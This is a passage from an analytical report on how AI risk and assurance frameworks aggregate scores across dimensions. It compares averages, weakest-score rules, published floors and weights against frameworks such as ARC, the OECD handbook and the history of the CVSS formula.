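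An average is meaningful only if the steps between scores are equal, which ranked labels don't guarantee. The weakest-score rule doesn't require equal steps, but it does require 0.7 for privacy to be as good as 0.7 for security. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, note that splitting one level into two on a single dimension can change the overall grade even though the assessed system hasn't changed.

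### The rules in twelve official frameworks

*A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (2024), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, examined how twelve frameworks combine different kinds of risk. The researchers looked for guidance from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and AI institutes, and excluded company documents and purely academic proposals. They used an OECD database to find countries with at least five policies on new technologies, searched the websites of the EU's institutions and checked earlier reviews. They kept only frameworks that gave some direction on combining risks, so the twelve probably offer more guidance on this than most.

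Even so, the researchers found only three numerical rules:

- Frameworks from Germany's Data Ethics Commission and Britain's Alan Turing Institute took the maximum risk level, which is the weakest-score rule on a scale where higher means riskier.
- The VCIO model, which rates how well a system complies with a set of values, took averages.
- Another added up risk points and subtracted for safeguards, as Canada's questionnaire does.

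None of these rules used different weights for different applications. The frameworks with instructions to consider the context had no formula for doing so. An unexplained decision matters more when a tool stops someone's benefits than when it recommends a film, but a fixed formula gives explanations the same weight in both cases.

The researchers recommended that legal, ethical and subject experts write a profile for each type of use, setting out how much each dimension matters. An assessor could depart from the profile only with a good reason. It would also cover benefits, since people may accept a risk for a better diagnosis that they wouldn't accept for a company's profit. Technical experts would draw up standard lists of faults and tests for each type of model. The researchers suggested Fraunhofer's own assessment catalogue, one of the twelve frameworks, as a starting point for those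 lists.

They also warned against relying on numbers alone. A doctor who uses AI to classify strokes needs detailed documentation of the system's limits. An assessor could measure the length of that documentation, but a long document may still explain little.

Profiles would reduce the welfare tool's advantage, but high scores could still make up for a very low one. If the profile for benefit-fraud tools gave explanations a weight of 0.3 and divided the rest equally, the tool would average 0.69 and fall just behind its rival. But fairness would then have a weight of only 0.14, so a tool that scored zero for fairness and 0.9 for everything else would still average 0.77.

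### Context weights in newer frameworks

Some newer frameworks let the context change the weights. *AURA* gives each dimension a weight and then weights the contexts within it. *CORTEX* (2025), which scores vulnerabilities in AI systems, lets organisations set their own weights or keep the defaults. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) suggests that the team behind an internal system might give less weight to financial risks and more to whether people can contest a decision. These frameworks mostly leave the choice of weights to the user, so two departments could both follow the guidance and still score the same tool differently.

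The British toolkit also lets teams choose how to combine scores. It multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. Where a risk could have several outcomes, a team can use either a weighted average of their impacts or the highest one. For example, if a wrongful suspension has a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 5 on the claimant and 2 on the department's finances, the risk scores 10.5 with equal weights and 15 with the highest impact.

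The Australian Government's *Inherent risk assessment* has a stricter rule, under which the highest rating in any category becomes the overall rating. If assessors are uncertain or disagree about a rating, they must choose the higher one.

A score labelled "worst case" may still be an average rather than the weakest score. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a tool for gathering evidence under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, offers a choice between mean and worst-case scoring. The worst-case option takes a model's lowest score on each test item and averages these across a group of items. If a model's lowest score was zero on 5 items and 100 on the other 95, its "worst-case" result would be 95.

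*AURA* keeps the average but also measures how unevenly the risk is spread, which shows when a low average hides one or two serious problems. If risk is 1 minus each score, the welfare tool has an average risk of 0.22 and a variance of 0.07, while its rival has an average risk of 0.30 and no variance. The variance helps only if somebody acts on it, because a department that approved every tool with an average risk below 0.25 would still wrongly approve the welfare tool.

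### A grade set by the worst stage

Kim and colleagues' framework, built at Carnegie Mellon University, applies the weakest-score rule twice. It divides a system's life into five stages, from deciding what the system is for to monitoring it in use, and divides those stages into 41 subcategories. The assessor rates every subcategory once for the process and once for the outcome, for a total of 82 ratings. The worst rating in a stage determines the stage's grade, and the worst stage grade determines the overall grade.

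| Worst finding in the stage | Grade |
|---|---|
| Assessor lacked the access needed to give a rating | 1: inadequate access |
| "Lagging" | 2: does not meet baseline expectations |
| "Basic" | 3: meets the baseline but not best practice |
| "Intermediate" or "Industry-Leading" | 4: meets best practice |

Requiring at least "Intermediate" on all 82 ratings for the top grade is very demanding. A system with a 99 per cent chance of reaching "Intermediate" on each rating, independently of the others, would have only a 44 per cent chance of getting the top grade. Subcategories also count equally, so a team that never considered whether to publish its methods could get the same grade as one with no plan for switching off a harmful model. But the report shows all 82 ratings in a colour-coded table, so a careful reader can tell the two teams apart.

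Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. One was a tool that labelled business documents at a private company with more than 1,000 employees. Four people who had worked on the tool told the researchers that managers had pushed for it to show that the company was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. The team hadn't properly consulted the staff who were meant to use it. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for", and the company never deployed it.

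The other system, the housing-assistance tool, was still in testing. Three successive teams had worked on it, and one person struggled to answer questions about work done long before. A staff member who would use the tool wanted to know how it affected people later on, but had no way to find out.

These pilots show that the interviews can uncover real problems, but are weak evidence for the grading rule. Kim and colleagues revised the framework after the first pilot, so that pilot was partly a design exercise. They collected no data, performance results or documents from either system, which left them with no evidence for the outcome ratings. The rule refers to subcategories that cannot be rated "for both process and output", which could mean that either rating is missing or that both are. If one missing outcome rating is enough to trigger the lowest grade, both systems should have got a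 1.

### An override that does all the work

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score AI agents from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on twelve dimensions, such as how sensitive an agent's data is and whether anyone can undo its actions. The framework averages the dimensions that apply and also keeps the highest score, which it calls the critical dimension. It assigns the tiers as follows:

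- **High:** any dimension scores 3, or the agent acts with full autonomy while its user can only watch.
- **Medium:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Agents with the next two levels of autonomy also move up to this tier if they are on the borderline.
- **Low:** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

A hypothetical agent with eleven scores of 1 and one score of 3 averages 1.17 (14 ÷ 12). That average alone would put it well inside the Low tier, but the override makes it High. The table compares it with four of Liu and colleagues' examples.

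| Agent | Scores of 1 | Scores of 2 | Scores of 3 | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1.17 | High |
| Knowledge assistant | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1.17 | Medium |
| Transaction agent | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1.25 | Medium |
| Decision support | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1.42 | High |
| Autonomous agent | 0 | 8 | 4 | 2.33 | High |

The invented agent and the knowledge assistant have the same average score but belong in different tiers, because one severe risk is not equivalent to two moderate ones. The decision-support system is in the High tier only because it may handle regulated data, such as medical records.

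The average never separates the Medium tier from the Low one, although Liu and colleagues say they kept it for that purpose. If the average is 1.5 or more, at least one score must be 2 or 3, which already puts the agent in the Medium or High tier. ARC is therefore a weakest-score rule with an extra test for autonomy, and the average only describes how widely the risk is spread.

The override also depends on the accuracy of the scores it acts on. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as able to carry out purchases and payments, and ARC's scoring guide gives a 3 for "full transaction execution authority". But the example transaction agent gets a 1 for its authority to act, the score for an agent that can only read or advise. Changing that score to 3 would raise the average only to 1.42 but would move the agent from Medium to High.

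ARC may put too many systems in the top tier. Four of its seven example types are High and none is Low. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to add protections. These are good arguments, since a High tier brings stricter controls, not a ban. But a department also needs the tiers to decide where to spend its effort. If staff health records count as regulated data, a tool that looks up sick leave and one that stops benefit payments would both be High, and the department would need some other way to decide which to examine first.

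### Missing evidence and dimensions that do not apply

Assessors may leave a dimension blank because it is irrelevant or because nobody has the evidence to score it. The welfare tool reads forms and controls no machinery, so a framework can drop irrelevant dimensions such as physical safety and average the rest, as ARC does. Giving an irrelevant dimension full marks instead would wrongly raise the average of a tool that scored 0.6 on five relevant dimensions from 0.60 to 0.67.

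The case is different when evidence should exist but doesn't. Suppose the supplier's own tests show that the tool deserves 0.2 for explanations, and the supplier can choose whether to share the results.

| Treatment of the explanations score | Average | Weakest score |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier shares the tests: 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Supplier withholds them, and the framework drops the dimension | 0.90 | 0.90 |
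| Supplier withholds them, and the framework scores it 0 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

If the framework drops the dimension when evidence is missing, the supplier gains by withholding a low score under either rule. This breaks monotonicity, because better evidence earns a worse result. The problem is worse under the weakest-score rule than under the average, since withholding one score raises the result from 0.20 to 0.90. Scoring missing evidence as zero removes the incentive, but it can be harsh on a supplier who could not get the evidence.

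Kim and colleagues solve the problem by grading inadequate access below failure to meet the baseline. A company that opens its records and turns out to be lagging gets a 2, while one that keeps them closed gets a 1. But the grades look like a ranking of systems, and a good system with one missing document gets a lower grade than one the assessor knows to be bad throughout. A separate label such as "not established" would be clearer, as long as buyers and regulators treated it as a failure. The incentive to open records also works only on companies that have to undergo an assessment. One expert told Kim and colleagues that they could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to one.

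Another option is to give partial credit when evidence is weak or missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three dimensions, one of which is whether the auditor's AI tools share technology with the system they are checking. If either side won't disclose what its technology is built on, the grade can't exceed 1. Gilda and Gilda suggest default limits for different kinds of evidence, which others can adjust. Ratings by another AI model could earn at most 0.70, however many there were, while a controlled human evaluation could earn 0.95.

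A record can be authentic and still lack some of the evidence it should contain. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and found that 82 of its readings might be incomplete, 74 of them because they had stopped exactly at the software's size limit. A log of the welfare tool's decisions that stopped after the first 10,000 claims would have the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include a statement of whether it is complete, what it covers and what it leaves out.

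The assessor should decide whether a dimension is irrelevant, and publish the reason, because a supplier has a motive to call an awkward dimension "not applicable". Where evidence is missing, the assessor can work out the result for the best and worst possible scores. The welfare tool's average would be between 0.75 and 0.92, so it would pass a threshold of 0.6 however its explanations scored. Its weakest score could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, so if the department judged the tool by its weakest score, it couldn't approve the tool until it had the evidence.

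### The case for the weakest-score rule

The weakest-score rule makes most sense when one dimension's failure undermines the others. Gilda and Gilda call such dimensions serial, and call dimensions parallel when each can fail without affecting the rest. Accuracy and fluency are serial, because fluent writing is of little use if the facts are wrong. A model's performance in English and in Spanish is parallel. The welfare tool's explanations are partly serial, because caseworkers can't correct a flag they don't understand, and a low error rate matters less than it seems when they can't make corrections. Record-keeping is closer to parallel, because poor records make mistakes harder to investigate but don't stop a caseworker from noticing them.

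Using the weakest score also suits situations where somebody is looking for a weakness. Ghanem and Al-Bander's other two dimensions are who controls the auditor and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. A regulator might appoint a fully independent auditor who uses the audited company's AI model and relies on the system's account of itself. The grades would be 3, 0 and 0, which average 1. The weakest score, 0, is fairer because a company that can write its own evidence doesn't need to corrupt the auditor.

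Ghanem and Al-Bander compared several rules in a mathematical model of all 64 combinations of the three grades. For each combination, they calculated the chance that an audit would find and report a fault the system had missed, assuming the fault was of the type the audit was worst at finding. They then put these chances and the rules' results on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Combinations rated too high | Combinations rated too low |
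|---|---|---|
| Average | 59 of 64 | 3 of 64 |
| Weakest score | 17 of 64 | 15 of 64 |
| Product of the three grades | 10 of 64 | 22 of 64 |
| Full marks for 3, 3, 3 and zero for anything else | 0 of 64 | 23 of 64 |

The average did badly, but the weakest-score rule wasn't clearly the best. The product was less likely than the weakest-score rule to rate an audit too high and ranked the combinations slightly more accurately. Any sufficiently pessimistic rule will rarely overrate an audit, as the last row shows. Ghanem and Al-Bander kept the weakest-score rule partly because it is easy to read and identifies the dimension that needs attention.

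The model contains no data from real audits, and its authors chose the probabilities. It also calculates the chance of catching a fault by multiplying together one factor for each dimension, so a low factor on any dimension greatly lowers the result. A grade of 0 for control of the auditor or for the evidence reduces the chance to zero, and a 0 for shared technology keeps it below 10 per cent. An average was bound to look too generous under those assumptions. The result therefore supports cautious rules where the dimensions depend on one another, but provides little evidence about other cases.

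### What the weakest score leaves out

A rule that uses only the lowest score ignores all the others. The welfare tool, with one score of 0.2 and five of 0.9, gets the same result as a tool that scores 0.2 on all six dimensions. Its supplier also can't raise the combined score by improving any dimension except the weakest.

The lost information can reverse a ranking. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an audit with grades of 1, 3 and 3 has a 51.6 per cent chance of catching the type of fault it is worst at finding. An audit with grades of 2, 2 and 2 has only a 45.8 per cent chance, yet the weakest-score rule ranks it higher. Among audits with an overall grade of 1, the chance ranges from zero to 51.6 per cent. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require auditors to publish all three grades and treat the overall one as a summary.

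The rule can also produce odd results when the scales aren't comparable. Gilda and Gilda ranked 54 language models on ten tests from a public leaderboard, HELM Lite, and found that the top five by average and the top five by weakest score shared no models. They present this as a sign of how much averages can hide, but the weakest result was typically on a translation test, which measures how closely a model's wording matches a human translation. Even an excellent translation can score low on that measure because there are many good ways to translate a sentence. Ranking models by their weakest score may therefore have mostly ranked them by their translation scores. A framework that uses this rule has to define its scales so that the same number means an equally serious problem on each.

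Another objection is that the rule leaves no room for trade-offs. For example, a more accurate model may be harder to explain. Suppose one version of the welfare tool scores 0.70 for error rates and 0.80 for explanations, and a more complex version scores 0.95 and 0.65. The simpler version ranks higher under the rule because its lowest score is higher, but the complex one might wrongly flag far fewer people. A rule that considers only the worst risk also cannot weigh risks against benefits, even though the Fraunhofer researchers point out that EU law allows a medical device onto the market if its benefits outweigh its risks.

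The Australian Government leaves benefits out of the risk rating and considers them when deciding whether to go ahead. This is better than including them in the score, particularly when the people who benefit are not the people who bear the risks. Taxpayers gain when the welfare tool catches fraud, but its mistakes harm honest claimants. If prevented fraud counted as a seventh dimension, a high score there could hide that harm. When benefits are considered separately, whoever approves the tool has to say openly that the savings justify the harm.

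One objection to using the lowest score is that measurement error biases it downward, because the lowest of several scores is likely to be one with a negative error. If a system has the same true score on every dimension and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average is unbiased, but the expected minimum is below the true score by 0.56 standard deviations with two dimensions, 1.27 with six and 1.63 with twelve.

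Suppose the rival tool's true score is 0.70 on all six dimensions, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.05. Its lowest measured score will average about 0.64. If approval requires 0.65 on every dimension, the tool has a 16 per cent chance of falling short on any given dimension and a 65 per cent chance of falling short on at least one. With twelve dimensions, the chance of rejection rises to 87 per cent, even though the tool's true scores all meet the requirement. A framework therefore becomes stricter when it adds dimensions without changing its threshold.

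Testing four times as many cases would halve the error and cut the chance of wrongly rejecting the rival on six dimensions from 65 to 13 per cent. Errors also cause fewer wrongful rejections when they are shared across dimensions. If one harsh assessor marked every dimension down by the same amount, the tool's chance of rejection would be 16 per cent however many dimensions there were. Letting a supplier repeat only the tests it failed would be a poor solution, because a bad tool could eventually pass by chance.

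### Floors with a published profile

The department can avoid most of these problems by setting a minimum score for each dimension, requiring a minimum average as well, and publishing every score. If it set the minimums at 0.5 for each dimension and 0.65 for the average, the welfare tool would fail because its score for explanations is too low, and the rival would pass with an average of 0.70. The minimum average would also rule out a tool that scored exactly 0.5 on every dimension.

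This rule allows trade-offs, but only above the floors. Both versions of the welfare tool in the earlier example would meet the floors, so the department could choose the complex one because it makes fewer mistakes. Measurement error also matters less. The rival's true scores are four standard deviations above the floors, and a tool that good would very rarely fall below one by chance, although a tool with true scores close to 0.5 still could.

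*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) gives another reason for separate thresholds, arguing that some dimensions protect different things, so a high score on one doesn't make up for a low score on another. A system might be open about its uncertainty and cite its sources well, but fail to take one group of users seriously. A high total score would wrongly suggest that this group can rely on the system too.

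Floors also have drawbacks. Somebody has to choose them, and like the boundaries between risk tiers, they separate tools that are almost the same. Dimensions may also need different floors. The department might demand 0.7 for error rates and explanations, which determine whether honest people keep their income, and accept 0.4 for record-keeping while the supplier improves it. It should publish the floors before it sees any scores, so it can't adjust them to suit a tool it already wants to buy.

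Publishing the scores also lets other buyers apply their own priorities. A city that used the same tool only to choose files for a yearly audit, with no power to suspend payments, might accept weaker explanations. *AgentAudit* publishes all ten of its component scores with a confidence value for each. The confidence values are useful because a score of 0.52 from a thorough test is better evidence of meeting a floor than 0.55 from a handful of cases. For the welfare tool, the supplier would see from the published profile that it needs to fix the explanations, and that raising its five scores of 0.9 would not get the tool approved.

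## Where input scores and weights come from

The published profile shows that the welfare tool scored 0.2 for explanations, but not how the assessor arrived at that score or why explanations should count for a sixth of the average. A buyer needs that information to check the score and the weight.

### What an outsider needs to redo a score

| What to publish | Example for the welfare tool | What an outsider can then check |
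|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind each input | Caseworkers correctly explained 12 of 60 flags | Whether the test was fair and large enough |
| Scoring guide | The score is the share of flags explained correctly | Whether the evidence earns a 0.2 |
| Weights | One-sixth for each of six dimensions | Whether other priorities would change the result |
| Formula | Weighted average | Whether the total is right |
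| Thresholds | At least 0.5 on each dimension and 0.65 on average | Whether the decision follows from the scores |
| Version of each item | Tool 3.2, scoring guide 1.4 | Whether two scores are comparable |

Without the evidence, an outsider can only repeat the arithmetic. Some evidence, such as claimants' records, has to stay private, but the department could still publish the counts and let an approved researcher see the files.

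Software security has long had a rule of this kind. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), from FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish its "vector", a line of text that gives the version number and then the answer to every question behind the score. FIRST also wants each score labelled with the groups of questions the assessor used, because two scores of 7.5 can mean different things if only one takes account of current attacks.

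### A weight is an exchange rate

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices that compare countries, explains that the weights in a weighted average express trade-offs between dimensions. A weight of 0.3 does not mean that a dimension makes up 30 per cent of what matters, although it may naturally be read that way. If error rates have a weight of 0.45 and explanations 0.30, a tool that loses 0.1 on explanations can keep the same total by gaining 0.067 on error rates (0.1 × 0.30 ÷ 0.45).

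The practical meaning of that trade depends on the scales. Suppose a tool's error-rate score falls in a straight line from 1 if it flags no honest claims to 0 if it flags 10 per cent of them. A gain of 0.067 then means that the tool wrongly flags about 650 fewer claims a year, or 0.67 per cent of the department's 98,000 honest claims. By choosing these weights, the department has decided that being able to explain another 10 per cent of flags is worth 650 mistaken ones. If the error scale ran to 20 per cent instead, the same weights would make it worth 1,300 mistaken flags.

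Small changes in weights can also change which system wins. The table compares two tools that other suppliers have offered the department.

| | Error rates | Fairness | Explanations | Total with weights 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 | Total with weights 0.40, 0.25, 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.685 |
| Tool B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.685 | 0.695 |

Lowering the weight for error rates from 0.45 to 0.40 and adding the difference to explanations puts Tool B ahead, and a shift of 0.033 produces a tie. Few people could say why the weight should be 0.45 rather than 0.40.

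The geometric mean also involves trade-offs between dimensions. According to the OECD, weights measure importance only under aggregation rules that don't let a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another.

### How frameworks choose weights

Most indices weight all their variables equally. The OECD warns that this can disguise a lack of evidence or agreement, and that equal weighting is still a choice of weights. Weighting every question equally can also give topics unequal weight. If a framework asks eight questions about security and two about fairness, security has four times the weight of fairness.

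Equal weighting can also count the same thing twice. If a framework scores both the share of flags that caseworkers can explain and their opinion of the explanations, the two scores will probably rise and fall together, and explanations will get double weight. But correlation alone doesn't prove double counting. In an index of electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, and the OECD leaves open whether they measure one thing or two. Accuracy and fairness might be as closely correlated across AI systems, and a department would still want to know about both.

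Experts can set the weights instead. In one method, each expert divides a fixed number of points, such as 100, among the dimensions, giving more to those that matter more. The OECD considers this suitable for at most 10 to 12 dimensions, because a longer list puts too much strain on the experts. The exchange-rate problem also affects this method. An expert who gives 30 points to explanations is probably thinking about importance, and may not realize that the formula will turn those points into 650 mistaken flags.

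Statistical methods of setting weights don't measure how much each dimension matters, although they seem more objective. Principal components analysis groups dimensions by how closely they vary together, which has no necessary connection with how much harm each one causes. The "benefit of the doubt" method derives separate weights for each country from the data. Applying it to suppliers would be the opposite of cautious, because each product's score would give the most weight to whatever that product does best.

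Fitting weights to outcomes is more promising. A regulator could record which systems later caused serious harm and calculate which scores had predicted it. But there are few serious failures to learn from. A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten events per estimated weight, so a framework with six dimensions would need about 60 failures. Any flaws in the records also carry over into the fitted weights, as happened with the Austrian jobseeker formula.

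The remaining source is an open policy choice. Someone with authority over the department, such as a minister, could decide how many mistaken flags it should accept in exchange for clearer explanations. The OECD regards all weights as value judgements, whatever method produces them, and thinks an index can still be valid if the whole process is transparent. For AI assurance, it makes sense to use evidence to find out how many people a drop of 0.1 in a score would harm, and to have somebody accountable decide how much that harm matters compared with other harms. Canada, for example, publishes the points for each answer in its questionnaire, so critics can at least see what the government chose.

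### Testing whether the weights matter

Even when nobody can prove that a set of weights is right, an assessor can test whether the choice affects the result. The OECD distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which measures how far the result could move, from sensitivity analysis, which shows how much each source of uncertainty contributes. The assessor should also vary other choices that could change the result, such as which dimensions to include, how to fill in missing data, how to convert measurements to a common scale and how to combine the scores.

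If every set of three weights that adds up to 1 were equally plausible, Tool A would rank first under 37.5 per cent of them and Tool B under the rest. If the department's staff agree only that error rates should have the largest weight, Tool A ranks first under about 94 per cent of the remaining sets, so they can see that it is the more likely choice without settling the precise weights.

The scores are uncertain too. Suppose the assessor tested thousands of claims but interviewed only a few caseworkers, so that Tool A's scores have standard errors of 0.03 for error rates and 0.10 for explanations. With the first set of weights, Tool A's total then has a standard error of about 0.033, which is larger than its lead of 0.02. The explanation score accounts for 83 per cent of that total's variance, so the department would learn much more from extra interviews than from extra test claims.

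The OECD stresses that a robust ranking doesn't guarantee a sensible index, which depends mainly on a sound idea of what the index should measure. For example, if a framework left out wrongful suspensions, no change to its weights would reveal the omission.

### How CVSS builds its base score

CVSS is a good test of whether publishing a formula is enough, because anyone can recalculate its scores, yet critics have disputed the formula for years. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) studied version 3 in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That version's base score rates a flaw in general, regardless of who uses the software or whether anyone is attacking it.

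An assessor answers eight questions about the flaw. Seven of the answers correspond to numbers:

| Question | Possible answers and their values |
|---|---|
| Where can an attacker strike from? | Internet 0.85, local network 0.62, the machine itself 0.55, physical contact 0.20 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None 0.85, ordinary account 0.62, administrator 0.27 |
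| Must a user do something? | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |
| How much confidentiality, integrity and availability are lost? (three questions) | For each: total 0.56, some 0.22, none 0 |

The eighth question is whether the attack can cross a security boundary and affect other systems. If it can't, the calculation is:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A are the values for confidentiality, integrity and availability.
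- Exploitability = 8.22 × the product of the first four values.
- Base score = impact + exploitability, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

Suppose the welfare department's website has a flaw that exposes claimants' records but doesn't let an attacker change or delete them. The attack is simple and needs no help from a user.

| Flaw | Impact | Exploitability | Base score |
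|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet can read all the records | 3.60 | 3.89 | 7.5 (high) |
| Anyone with an ordinary account can read them all | 3.60 | 2.84 | 6.5 (medium) |
| Only an administrator can use the flaw to read them all | 3.60 | 1.23 | 4.9 (medium) |
| Anyone on the internet can read some of the records | 1.41 | 3.89 | 5.3 (medium) |

In the last two rows, CVSS rates a partial leak that anyone could cause as worse than a total leak that only an administrator could cause. That may be a sensible judgement, but it comes from constants in the formula, such as 0.27 and 6.42, that the specification doesn't explain.

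For attacks that cross a security boundary, the formula subtracts a term raised to the 15th power, which lowers the impact score by about 0.6 points for the most damaging flaws and by almost nothing for moderate ones. The specification gives no reason for this either.

According to Mell and colleagues, members of the group that maintains CVSS labelled a set of real flaws with one of five severity levels in 2014 and 2015. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put each flaw's score in the right range. There were only four ranges, so the mathematicians could choose between two neighbouring ranges for flaws in the two middle levels. They still couldn't make every flaw fit, and the specification reports an "acceptable deviation" of up to 0.5 points. The specification doesn't include the data, so an outsider can recalculate any score but can't repeat the process that produced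 the equation's constants.

According to FIRST's *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History*, the group adjusted the formulas for that earlier version partly to spread out the scores, which had tended to bunch together in a few places under the previous formulas. A wider spread makes a list of flaws easier to sort, but it isn't evidence that the order is right.

### NIST's comparison with expert opinion

Mell and colleagues tested whether the CVSS version 3 formula matches the judgement of the people who maintain CVSS. They chose the 66 most common combinations of answers, which covered 90 per cent of the version 3.1 scores in the US government's database of known flaws. Twelve experts from the maintaining group compared these combinations in pairs, rating one against the other on a five-point scale from much less severe to much more severe. The researchers told them to use their own opinion and ignore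 the existing scores. The experts took between 43 minutes and about eight hours, with an average of three and a half hours.

On average, two experts disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the pairs and put 14.4 per cent in opposite orders. One expert had entered every answer backwards, which the researchers noticed because those answers conflicted with everyone else's on 82 per cent of pairs. Another worked so quickly that the researchers had doubts and accepted the expert's offer to repeat the exercise. The second set of answers differed from the first on 28 per cent of pairs, but which set the researchers used made little difference to the final results.

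A voting method then merged the twelve rankings. Whenever one expert rated a flaw more severe than another flaw and a second expert rated it less severe, the method replaced their two votes with one vote for "equal". It started with the pairs on which the experts agreed most, and discarded 130 of the 2,145 pairwise judgements because they contradicted stronger ones. This produced a ranking of 16 groups of equally severe flaws.

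To measure the formula's error, the researchers looked for a set of scores that fit this ranking and stayed as close as possible to the real CVSS scores. The average gap was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40. For 65 of the 66 combinations, both scores fell in the same severity band. The exception had a CVSS score of 6.8 (medium) and an adjusted score of 7.2 (high). That put the acceptable deviation at 0.20 points, well below the 0.5 in the specification. When the researchers left out one expert at a time, the average gap stayed at 0.13, but the largest gap averaged 0.52.

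Mell and colleagues concluded that the formula represents its maintainers' opinion closely, though not perfectly, and that security staff can use it without understanding how it works. The study supports using the scores to rank common flaws. But the researchers chose the comparison scores to be close to the CVSS ones, which keeps the measured error low. If the experts judged one flaw somewhat worse than another, scores of 7.5 and 7.4 would fit their ranking, and so would 9.9 and 3.1. The small average gap between the two sets of scores is therefore little evidence that the distances between scores are right. The study also left 2,430 less common combinations untested.

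### The critics' case

Jonathan Spring, the NIST report's second author, had earlier co-written one of the best-known critiques of CVSS. It objected that the formula does arithmetic on ordered labels such as "low" and "high" without any justification, which is also Krisper's objection to risk matrices. The critique compared this to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". The NIST report agrees that such arithmetic is usually invalid, but defends the formula on the grounds that it only has to put flaws in the right order, so it has to be tested but doesn't have to be explained.

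This is a reasonable defence of a ranking, but people also use the scores in ways that depend on the numbers. Many security scanners raise an alert when a flaw's score passes a threshold, and some contracts require a fix within a set number of days. In *CVSS is dead to us*, the maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations, writes that some users have deleted parts of their operating system to silence an alert.

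Agreement with experts also doesn't show that the experts are right. When Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) released a draft of the study for comment, they acknowledged that they had no independent measure of true severity and asked readers to suggest data that could provide one. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* argues that CVSS scores don't correlate with which flaws attackers exploit. That would be a serious failure for a measure of risk but a less damaging one for a measure of severity, since a flaw can be very dangerous even if no attacker has used it yet.

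### What version 4 changed

FIRST replaced the CVSS formula in version 4, published in November 2023. Version 4 allows about 15 million combinations of answers, far too many for experts to compare, so the maintainers sorted them into 270 sets of similar severity. Experts compared the sets, and the Elo method, which ranks chess players from their game results, turned the comparisons into a ranking. The gap between two sets' ratings predicts how often an expert would call one more severe than the other, just as a 100-point gap in chess predicts that the higher-rated player will score about 64 per cent.

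Five of the more than 30 members of the maintaining group then marked where they thought the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical should fall, and FIRST used the average of their choices. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification points to a public table with a score for each set. A further calculation adjusts the score slightly for differences within a set.

This method is easier to defend than the old equation because each main score comes from a ranking instead of unexplained constants. FIRST describes the method step by step, but it collected the comparisons privately and doesn't include them in the description. An outsider can reproduce a score from the table but can't test how much the table depends on a few experts. The views of five people also decide whether a borderline flaw counts as high or critical.

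FIRST has accepted part of the critics' case. Its guide states that the base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that users supply information about current attacks and their own systems. Version 4 uses worst-case values for whatever they leave out. However, NVD, the US government's database, assesses only the base questions, so the most readily available score is still the worst-case one.

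The dispute is now more about whether a single number can serve everyone than about the equation. In TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University complain that too many organisations treat base scores as measures of their own risk. CERT/CC, a security centre at the same university, has built a version of CVSS 4 that gives a severity label instead of a numerical score. The maintainer of curl doubts that version 4 will help, because the same flaw can be critical for one user and irrelevant to another.

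Publication made one bad curl score easy to challenge. In late 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA scored a curl flaw at 9.1, or critical, although curl's own team had rated it low. CISA keeps its scores in a public file to which anyone can propose changes, and the curl maintainer proposed 5.3. Within 90 minutes CISA had changed the score to 3.4, but it gave no reason, so nobody outside the agency could tell why 3.4 was better than 5.3.

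### Two AI frameworks and their hidden weights

Frameworks for AI face the same choices, sometimes less obviously. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes checking AI systems continuously instead of auditing them once a year. Software tools test an organisation's controls, and the framework converts each result to a success or a failure. It then combines the results up a tree, from individual claims to whole systems and organisations. Lupo and colleagues demonstrated the method by mapping the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. They also rated the method "posture-ready" on a benchmark they designed themselves, which is weak evidence that it works.

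Converting results to success or failure makes the threshold part of the scoring guide. If the limit for flagging honest claims is 5 per cent, a tool that flags 4.9 per cent of them gets the same result as one that flags 0.1 per cent.

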